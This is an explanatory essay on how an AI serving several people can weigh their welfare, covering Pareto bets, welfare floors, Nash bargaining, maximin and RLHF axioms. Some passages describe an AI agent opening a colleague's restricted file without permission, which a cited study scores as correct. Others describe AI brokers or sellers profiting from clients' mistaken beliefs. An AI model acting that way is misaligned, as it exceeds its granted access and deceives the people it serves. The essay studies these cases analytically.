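Ana and Ben share a robot that will soon divide a cake neither of them has seen. Ana is 90% sure that it is red, Ben is 90% sure that it is green, and neither cares about the colour for its own sake. If the robot splits the cake evenly, each gets half. If it gives the whole cake to whoever turns out to be right, each expects 0.9 of a cake. Both therefore prefer the second plan, even though it will leave one of them with nothing.

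The bet is a Pareto improvement on the even split ex ante (by each person's own expectations) but not ex post (by the outcome), because the loser drops from half a cake to none. The two people's expected shares add up to 1.8 cakes, so at least one of them must be badly mistaken. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that everyone uses the same probabilities.

### More weight for better predictions

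The cake example comes from Critch, who assigns a utility of 20 to half a cake and 30 to a whole one. Ana and Ben each expect a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet, compared with 20 from the even split.

Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with a fixed weight *r* for Ana and 1 − *r* for Ben. Giving Ana everything scores 30*r*, giving Ben everything scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting the cake scores 20. The split wins if *r* is between a third and two-thirds. Outside that range, the same person gets the whole cake whatever its colour. No fixed weights produce the bet, although both owners prefer it to the split. (This depends on the second half of the cake being worth less than the first. If half were worth 15, equal weights would make all three options tie, and the robot could use the colour to break the tie.)

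Every Pareto-efficient policy still maximises some weighted sum, as long as the robot calculates each person's expected utility from that person's own beliefs and chooses its whole policy before it observes anything. For each colour *o* that the robot might see, the sum includes the term

*w*₁*P*₁(*o*)*E*₁(*u*₁ | *o*) + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*)*E*₂(*u*₂ | *o*),

where *P*₁(*o*) is the probability Ana gives to that colour, *E*₁(*u*₁ | *o*) is the utility she expects once the robot has seen it, and the other half is the same for Ben. To maximise the whole sum, the robot has to maximise this term for the colour it actually sees. Ana's weight in it is *w*₁*P*₁(*o*), which is larger if she predicted that colour.

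Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, give the general rule for an AI that acts repeatedly:

new weight of person *i* ∝ *w*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ(*o* | *a*).

*w*ᵢ is person *i*'s starting weight, *o* is everything the AI has observed so far, and *a* is the list of actions it has taken. *P*ᵢ(*o* | *a*) is the probability of those observations, given those actions, under person *i*'s original beliefs. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we divide the weights by their total to make them add up to 1.

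If Ana and Ben start with equal weights and the cake is red, her weight becomes 0.9 and his becomes 0.1. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it. If each had been only 60% sure, her weight would have risen to 0.6 and the whole cake would have scored 18, so the robot would have split it. When people share the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

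Desai and colleagues tried the rule in a simulated frozen lake with two goals, one for each person. One person believed the agent always moved where it intended, and the other believed a fifth of its moves would slip. On a lake with no slipping, the agent first headed for the second person's goal, then turned towards the first person's after eight successful moves. Each success was 80% as likely under the second person's beliefs as under the first's, so eight of them cut the second person's relative weight to 0.8⁸, or 17% of what it had been. On a slippery lake, the first move slipped. The first person had thought this impossible, so that person's weight fell permanently to zero.

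The rule therefore takes away people's influence over an AI's goals when they make poor predictions about anything it observes. If every observation is twice as likely under Ana's beliefs as under Ben's, ten observations multiply her weight relative to his by 1,024, even though Ben's needs haven't changed. A designer who wants Ben's welfare to keep counting must reject some plans that both Ana and Ben would approve in advance.

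### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that it can be right to reject such plans. In his example, a poor, traditional country is deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and newcomers that it ends a way of life they consider backward. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but one group is wrong about what it will do. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an outsider no reason to build it, because the two groups' reasons contradict each other, though it gives no reason against building it either.

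He extends the argument to a case where everybody knows that the bridge will both destroy the traditions and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the first effect and puts up with the second, while the other does the reverse. This version is less convincing because nobody is mistaken, and each group prefers both effects together to having no bridge. Most political compromises are like this, and an AI that ignored them would have little agreement left to work with.

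Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give another example, in which two gentlemen are deciding whether to fight a duel. Fighting is worth 1 to the winner and −5 to the loser, who dies. Not fighting is worth 0 to both. Each man is at least 85% sure that he will win, so he expects at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 and prefers to fight. An AI that counts any unanimously approved plan as beneficial would help them fight. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, though they don't claim that society should forbid it.

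They propose applying the Pareto principle only to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its beliefs a weighted average of people's beliefs. With equal weights, the duel scores 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so society prefers that the men go home. A robot following this approach with equal weights would put the chance of a red cake at 50%. It would score the bet at 30 and the split at 40, so it would split the cake.

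The theorem leaves open how much weight each person's beliefs should get. If 99 villagers are sure a well is safe, and the one person who tested the water is sure it isn't, averaging their beliefs equally gives a 1% chance that the well is unsafe. Economists of the "ex post school", which Mongin discusses, would instead combine people's utilities with the decision-maker's own probabilities. An AI could then act on the water test, but the AI's errors could affect everyone.

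Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. In another of Mongin's examples, an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 5% are white, and Ana and Ben each draw a ball in private, look at it and put it back. Both happen to draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each sees a 5% chance that together they drew an even number of white balls. An observer who knows the set-up and hears both answers can work out that both drew white, so the number is even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects on similar grounds to Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's proposal, because the proposal can commit society to a preference that everyone would drop after pooling what they know. An AI that talks to many people separately is often in the observer's position. If Ana and Ben allow it, the AI can tell each of them the other's answer and ask them again.

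Recent work suggests that the conflict is hard to avoid. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies a planner who allows for many possible probabilities and finds some more plausible than others. If people's tastes vary enough and the planner respects every unanimous preference, the planner must give somebody's preferences zero weight unless there is a set of probabilities that everyone considers the most plausible. A slight difference between people's favourite estimates is enough. Critch's robot avoids this result by judging Ana's gains by Ana's beliefs and Ben's by Ben's, without adopting a single view of the facts. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid it by overriding some unanimous preferences.

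People who are unsure may also appear to agree when they don't. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians, Ann and Bob, both put the chance of an event at between 20% and 80%. A reform is worth 30 to Ann if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and the reverse to Bob. The status quo is worth 0 to both. Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform if the chance is 80%, and Bob expects to gain 10 if it is 20%, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good. But the reform's payoffs add up to −40 whether or not the event happens. An AI that treated their shared hesitation as agreement would be combining Ann's most hopeful estimate with Bob's, though the two estimates can't both be right. Kurata and Nakamura would respect shared hesitation only where people's tastes don't conflict.

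### Trades, bets and mistakes

Many good deals involve some disagreement about the facts, so an AI that rejected them all would be too strict. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a milder test. A deal passes if everyone involved prefers it, and if there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it.

In one of their examples, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is 30%. He invests $1 million, which he loses if the company fails, in return for half of a $10 million profit if it succeeds. Barry expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million, and he would want the deal at any chance of success above one in six. The deal passes because it doesn't depend on their disagreement. The cake bet fails because Ana gains from it only if the chance of red is above two-thirds,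 and Ben only if it is below one-third.

The distinction matters most when an AI can make money from people's mistakes. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2012) describes a $100 bet between two economists about whether a pillow has natural or artificial filling. Each is 90% sure he is right. To find out, they have to cut the pillow open and split the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expects to gain $80 − $25 = $55, but together they are certain to lose $50. In a later paper of the same name, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) call an outcome inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs. The pillow bet is a simple case because the two economists together lose $50 under any belief about the filling.

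Suppose an AI broker can look up the filling and settle the bet without damaging the pillow, for a fee of $70 from each man. Each man still expects to gain $10, and the broker's owner gains $140. By everyone's expectations this is a Pareto improvement, though the winner gains only $30 and the loser loses $170. If the AI tells the men what the pillow contains before they bet, it earns nothing. If each man were only 60% sure, he would pay no more than $20, so the AI could earn more by making both men overconfident. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler think we should be troubled by a broker who can balance his books only if his clients disagree.

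Their test rules out this bet but allows some other sales that depend on a mistake. Suppose Ana would pay £200 to be rid of her back pain, and an AI offers her a £50 remedy that she believes works but the AI knows is useless. The sale passes because both would still want it if they both believed in the remedy, and the test doesn't require that shared belief to be true. A stricter version, which the paper credits to Gayer, requires everyone to gain according to each party's beliefs. Agnes and Barry's deal still passes, but the sale to Ana fails if the AI's own beliefs count, because by those beliefs she loses £50.

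A designer could also require the AI to tell people what it knows before asking for their approval. That is difficult if their approval trains the AI. *Position* (2026) argues that people say they want accurate answers but reward the ones that feel right, so a model trained on their ratings learns their misconceptions. It proposes making factual accuracy a minimum requirement, measured by how well the model's forecasts and stated confidence match what happens. It also discusses asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. This would expose the problem with the cake bet, since Ana would prefer the even split if the cake is green and Ben would if it is red. But *Position* presents this as only a partial remedy, because people's existing beliefs can influence their answers.

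### The case for agreeing in advance

Requiring everyone to gain ex post would rule out too much, including ordinary insurance, which people can agree on only before they know whose house will burn. Advance agreement could also help rivals share an AI instead of competing to build their own. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) discusses office assistants that serve a whole team, robots that serve a family, and powerful systems that two nations own jointly. If the nations can't agree on what a shared system should do, they may race to build separate ones, which leaves each less time to make its system safe.

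Suppose the cake stands for the benefits of such a system, and each country expects 22 from building alone because it thinks it would probably win the race. Both would race rather than accept an even split worth 20, but they would rather build together if they could bet on their conflicting forecasts, since that bet is worth 27 to each. Critch assumes each side already knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind, so neither is exploiting the other's ignorance. In practice, each may know things the other doesn't, or lie about its beliefs to get better terms. Critch leaves both problems to future work.

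The agreement also has to hold after one side loses. Desai and colleagues estimated what the losing person would expect at each step on the frozen lake. That person's expectations stayed high until the agent changed direction, then fell sharply, and at that point a real partner might want to quit. A smaller bet could prevent this. Suppose three-quarters of the benefits are worth 26 to a country, a quarter is worth 11, and a country that leaves after losing can still get 10 by itself. If the winner takes three-quarters, each side expects 0.9 × 26 + 0.1 × 11 = 24.5 at the start, which is still better than racing, and the loser gets 11 by staying instead of 10 by leaving.

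## Which alignment targets can weigh gains against losses?

Several alignment targets let an AI weigh some people's gains against others' losses while still giving some protection to those who would lose. A designer can therefore give up the Pareto-only definition without letting an AI ruin one person for a larger total benefit.

Suppose an AI plans the route of a bus that Ana, Ben and Cleo share. The fast route skips Ana's stop, the mixed route serves it at some times of day, and the slow route always serves it. The table shows how much each person gains from each route compared with a route picked at random, on a scale common to all three people.

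| Route | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total | Product | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −2 | 12 | 10 | 20 | ruled out | −2 |
| Mixed | 2 | 8 | 6 | 16 | 96 | 2 |
| Slow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 |

An AI that adds up gains picks the fast route. The Pareto-only definition excludes that route because Ana loses 2, and it can't rank the other two routes.

### A welfare floor for each person

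*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Zachary Wojtowicz, Michelle Si, Finale Doshi-Velez and Ariel Procaccia, keeps the goal of a large total but adds a welfare floor for each person. The AI picks the option with the largest total among those that leave everybody at or above their floor. With a floor of −2, the AI still picks the fast route. With a floor of 0, nobody may do worse than under random choice, so it picks the mixed route. With a floor of 3 it picks the slow route, and no route meets a floor above 4.

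To apply floors to a real model, the paper first summarises the model's behaviour as an *impact vector*. It treats every decision as a choice between two options and describes each option by a list of numerical features. The impact is then

ψ = the average of α × (*p* − ½) over all the model's decisions,

where α is the difference between the two options' features and *p* is the probability that the model picks the first option. A model that chooses at random has a *p* of ½ every time, so its impact is zero.

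For example, suppose one answer is 2 points more detailed and 1 point less friendly than another, and a model picks it 90% of the time. If the model makes no other decisions, its impact is (0.9 − 0.5) × (2, −1) = (0.8, −0.4). Ana values a point of detail at 3 and a point of friendliness at 1, so her welfare is 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.4 = 2. Ben values a point of friendliness at 5 and doesn't care about detail, so his welfare is −2, compared with 0 if the model tossed a coin.

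Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the numbers in the impact vector, and so is total welfare. A floor on welfare is therefore a linear constraint, and finding the best impact that satisfies it is a linear programming problem, which computers solve routinely.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best model under a set of floors also maximises

(*w*₁ + η₁)*u*₁ + (*w*₂ + η₂)*u*₂ + … + (*w*ₙ + ηₙ)*u*ₙ,

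where *w*ᵢ is person *i*'s ordinary weight, *u*ᵢ is their welfare, and ηᵢ is an extra weight that is zero unless the person is exactly at their floor. So a floor that affects the choice works like extra weight on the person it protects.

We can see this in the bus example if the AI may alternate between routes. Under a floor of 0, it can run the fast route one day and the mixed route the next. Ana then averages 0, Ben 10 and Cleo 8, for a total of 18, compared with 16 if the AI runs the mixed route every day. If the AI instead has no floor but counts Ana's gains and losses twice, the fast route scores 20 − 2 = 18, the mixed route 16 + 2 = 18, and the slow route 12 + 4 = 16. The fast and mixed routes tie, so the floor has the same effect as one extra unit of weight on Ana. That extra weight also equals the amount the total falls when the floor rises by one point. Above a floor of 2, the AI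 has to start using the slow route, and each further point lowers the total by two.

The floor in this model applies to a person's average over all the AI's decisions. The bus still skips Ana's stop every other day, which a Pareto test of each day's decision would forbid.

An appendix to the paper describes a rule based on "public spirit", which lets people bear a loss when the benefit to the group is large enough. It requires that

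(1 − γ) × the person's loss ≤ γ × the average gain,

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how public-spirited people are. On the fast route Ana loses 2 and the average gain is 6.7, so the rule allows this route if γ is above about 0.23. If γ is 0, the rule forbids every loss.

The designer chooses the weights, the floors and γ. A floor of 0 may be too low, because it only guarantees that people do as well as they would with a model that answers at random, and that could be worse for them than having no AI. Wojtowicz and colleagues also suggest floors based on what each person could gain, for example that nobody may lose more than 5% of their best achievable result. They acknowledge that these choices concentrate power in whoever makes them, and they leave it to others to decide who that should be. But they point out that developers already make a similar choice in ordinary training, because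 recruiting people to rate a model's answers gives those people weight.

Floors can also give people a reason to lie. If Ana falsely claims that the mixed route is worse for her than a random one, an AI that uses a floor of 0 and has to pick a single route will choose the slow route, so she gains 4 instead of 2.

### Testing floors on 2,387 people's preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how floors would affect 2,387 annotators who had chosen between AI responses for a dataset called Community Alignment. They described the responses by 15 features and estimated how much each annotator valued each feature. They then compared floors with three other methods:

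- The utilitarian method maximises total welfare.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, pools everyone's choices and trains one model on them.
- A "random dictatorship" picks one annotator by lottery and gives that person the model they would like best.

Under all three, some annotators did worse than they would have under random choice. The floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose towards 0.

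RLHF is close to the random dictatorship. If a model faces the same kinds of questions in use as in training, RLHF affects each person's welfare as though the model answered every question by picking an annotator at random and copying their choice. This tends to give strong preferences no more weight than weak ones. If 99 people slightly prefer an answer that seriously harms a hundredth person, the model will usually give that answer.

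The random dictatorship achieved 26.0% less total welfare than the utilitarian method on the Community Alignment data. In three other datasets, the loss was 15.7% for choices about who should get a kidney, 31.0% for choices about where to send donated food, and 41.8% for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The loss was larger in datasets where people were more evenly divided.

Most of the loss caused by the floors came from a few annotators. When the researchers removed one of these people from the calculation, that person's floor disappeared and everyone else did better. A few people with unusual preferences can therefore have a large influence, which is a milder form of the problem that Gregg and Jeff cause for a Pareto test. A designer can reduce this influence by lowering the floor, but a strict Pareto test has no such adjustment.

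The floors also protect only estimated welfare. On the Community Alignment data, the estimates correctly predicted 74.5% of held-out choices. A more flexible model of people's preferences predicted 77.3%, and its estimates of each person's welfare correlated at 0.79 with the original ones. Some people might therefore be above their floor under one model and below it under the other.

### Multiplying gains or raising the smallest

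The Nash bargaining solution, which Dalrymple uses to choose among win-win plans, picks the option *x* that maximises

(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ(*x*) − *d*ₙ),

where *d*ᵢ is what person *i* would get without an agreement. It considers only options that leave nobody below that level. If the random route is what happens without an agreement, the fast route is out and the mixed route beats the slow one by 96 to 64. Moving from the slow route to the mixed one halves Ana's gain, doubles Ben's and raises Cleo's by half, so the product grows by half.

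On the mixed route, where Ana gains 2 and Ben gains 8, a tiny extra benefit to Ana counts four times as much as the same benefit to Ben. These weights depend on the baseline, though nobody picks them directly. Suppose Ana would be at −5 without an agreement because she has no car. The products for the fast, mixed and slow routes become 360, 336 and 144, so the Nash solution now picks the fast route, and Ana loses her stop because she has the most to lose if the talks fail.

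Maximin picks the option that is best for whoever does worst under it:

maximise over *x* the smallest of *u*₁(*x*), *u*₂(*x*), …, *u*ₙ(*x*).

Applied to gains, it picks the slow route, where the smallest gain is 4. This is the same as setting the highest minimum gain that everyone can reach. It would still pick the slow route if the mixed route gave Ben 8,000 points instead of 8.

Maximin can give a different answer if the designer applies it to people's *levels* of welfare. Suppose a random route would leave Ana at 20, and Ben and Cleo at 5 each. The fast route would put Ana, Ben and Cleo at 18, 17 and 15, the mixed route at 22, 13 and 11, and the slow route at 24, 9 and 9. The worst-off person has the most under the fast route, so maximin now selects it, even though Ana ends up 2 points lower than with a random route, because it helps people who have less. Maximin gives all the weight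 to the worst-off person, but the designer has to decide how to identify that person.

### Simulating what people would agree to

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, want an AI to do what the affected people would agree to if they could bargain with full information and unlimited time. Bringing everyone together is rarely practical, so the AI would approximate their agreement. It could simulate the negotiation, apply weights that people had settled on earlier, or follow a simple rule. Levine and colleagues suggest choosing the method with the highest value of

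expected (product of everyone's gains − cost of using the method).

The product is the Nash formula again. A full simulation is worth its cost when the stakes are high and the situation is unusual.

In the bus example, a simulated negotiation with the random route as the fallback leads to the mixed route. Methods that take less computation can give different answers. Levine and colleagues think equal weights might be a reasonable default for an AI that relies on stored weights, and equal weights favour the fast route. A rule against skipping stops favours the slow route.

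They tested the approach on DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They developed their prompts on 130 stories in which a stranger offers Hank money to do something to his absent neighbour's property. In one "hard" case, Hank would get $1 million for replacing a flower in the neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. In an "easy" case, he would get ten cents for pouring concrete down the drains.

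The main test used 240 cases about AI agents. In one, a research assistant could rescue a $1 million grant application by opening a colleague's restricted file without permission. Half the cases were hard, meaning that breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. The researchers counted breaking the rule as correct in the hard cases and obeying it as correct in the easy ones.

When Levine and colleagues told models to simulate a negotiation, the models got nearly every case right but produced the most text. When told to follow rules, the models used little text and did well on the easy cases but got many of the hard ones wrong. When the models chose between the two methods themselves, their accuracy and the length of their answers fell in between. Having this choice seemed to help the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

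The high scores are less impressive than they look, because in the simulated negotiation prompt the researchers told the models to treat whatever the bargainers agreed on as the moral answer, then marked the answers by the same standard. The test also avoids difficult trade-offs, since its hard cases are supposed to benefit everyone. It is doubtful that everyone benefits even in the flower story, because the neighbour gains only if Hank shares the $1 million, and nothing obliges him to. Like the Kaldor-Hicks test, the simulated agreement can rely on compensation that nobody pays.

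People negotiating in person can set the terms themselves, but in a simulated negotiation the AI has to estimate what each person wants and what would happen without a deal. Its developers influence those estimates. Levine and colleagues suggest taking rules from democratic processes and consulting people again when an important new situation arises.

### The Pareto principle as a minimum

If a new bus route were better than the mixed route for all three people, the mixed route would not be the best choice under any of these targets. They all satisfy the Pareto principle in this sense, though they differ on what to do when people's interests conflict. Standard training methods can fail to meet even this requirement.

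Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models that score a response by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. For every person who prefers response *a* to response *b*, training adds a penalty of

ln(1 + *e*^(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))),

where *r* is the model's score. The penalty is large if the model scores *b* well above *a*. Training then looks for the weights with the lowest total penalty. Ge and colleagues proved that with this penalty, and with a broad class of similar ones, the trained model can score one response above another even though everybody prefers the other.

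Hollender and Kraiczy use an example with one person and three responses to explain how this happens. The table gives a numerical version, in which the person values a point of accuracy at 0.5 and a point of courtesy at 1.

| Response | Accuracy | Courtesy | Person's score | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

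The squares of the model's two feature weights must add up to 1, so giving more weight to one feature leaves less for the other. The first response is at least a full point more accurate than the others, while the second and third differ by only a tenth of a point on each feature. Training reduces the penalty most by concentrating on the large differences, so it gives accuracy a weight of 0.998 and courtesy only 0.055. The model then scores the second response above the third, although the only person in the example prefers the third. Weights of 0.45 for accuracy and 0.89 for courtesy would have put all three in the right order.

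When several people disagree, training limits the weights without an explicit rule, because any large difference in scores incurs a heavy penalty for each person who preferred the lower-scoring response.

Ge and colleagues also designed a method that avoids the problem. It considers only rankings that a weighted sum of features can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Within those limits, it fills in the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response that wins the most majority votes against the others. The requirement to respect unanimous preferences has to be added separately, because Ge and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can guarantee to respect them if it uses only the majority's preference in each pair.

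Later work has tried to keep the standard training method. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that replacing the weighted sum with a polynomial of any fixed degree, or with a small neural network, doesn't remove the problem. Changing the training data can remove it. If the comparisons cover all combinations of features evenly and the paired responses always differ by the same amount, then under some further assumptions a weighted sum respects unanimous preferences, even for responses that weren't in the training data. It can still go against consistent majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result by Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF respects majorities if only one person judges each comparison.

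Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report an error in Ge and colleagues' proof but say it can be corrected without changing the result. They ask how far a model's scores would have to depart from a weighted sum to respect unanimous and majority preferences. Their approach adjusts each response's score separately, which doesn't help with new responses, so the paper also develops a way to improve the weighted sum itself. On a dataset of real people's preferences, this second method violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences in total than standard training did.

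*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses a weaker requirement for models that choose their responses at random. If everybody prefers one response to another, the model must be at least as likely to give the preferred one.

The Pareto principle is a weak minimum requirement when a large crowd rates the responses, because so many people rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy think it is more useful when the "voters" are a few principles. The developer still decides which people or principles count as voters.

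### Training on examples of good behaviour

OpenAI's work on fifteen "beneficial traits" doesn't use a formula for weighing people's welfare. Jagadeesh and colleagues used a language model to write realistic conversations in twelve areas, including health, law and business, and paired each with criteria for a good response. They then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power, one with only standard training and the other with these conversations as 5% of its training.

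Two of the traits directly concern conflicts between people. "Power-asymmetry awareness" means protecting the weaker party, and "universalizable fairness" means applying standards that stay fair when people swap places.

| Trait | Standard training | With trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Power-asymmetry awareness | 0.499 | 0.724 |
| Universalizable fairness | 0.532 | 0.764 |

The scores come from conversations that neither model had seen in training, and they compare the two finished models rather than one model before and after training. The model with trait training refused requests slightly more often, but this doesn't explain its higher scores. In conversations where neither model refused, it scored 0.735 on power-asymmetry awareness and 0.777 on fairness, while the other model scored 0.509 and 0.549.

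These two traits don't determine which bus route the AI should choose. If Ana and Ben swapped places, an AI using equal weights, the Nash formula or maximin would make the same choice with the names reversed, so all three are fair in the sense that they don't favour anyone because of who they are. Concern for the weaker party might favour Ana if Ben and Cleo run the bus company, but not if she does. The model has to judge each case, and its judgments reflect the criteria it was trained on, which don't specify how much anyone's welfare counts.

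Jagadeesh and colleagues themselves chose the traits, based on recurring concerns in alignment research. They write that the traits are "not intended to be an answer" to the question of which values AI should have, and that settling this question requires public deliberation.
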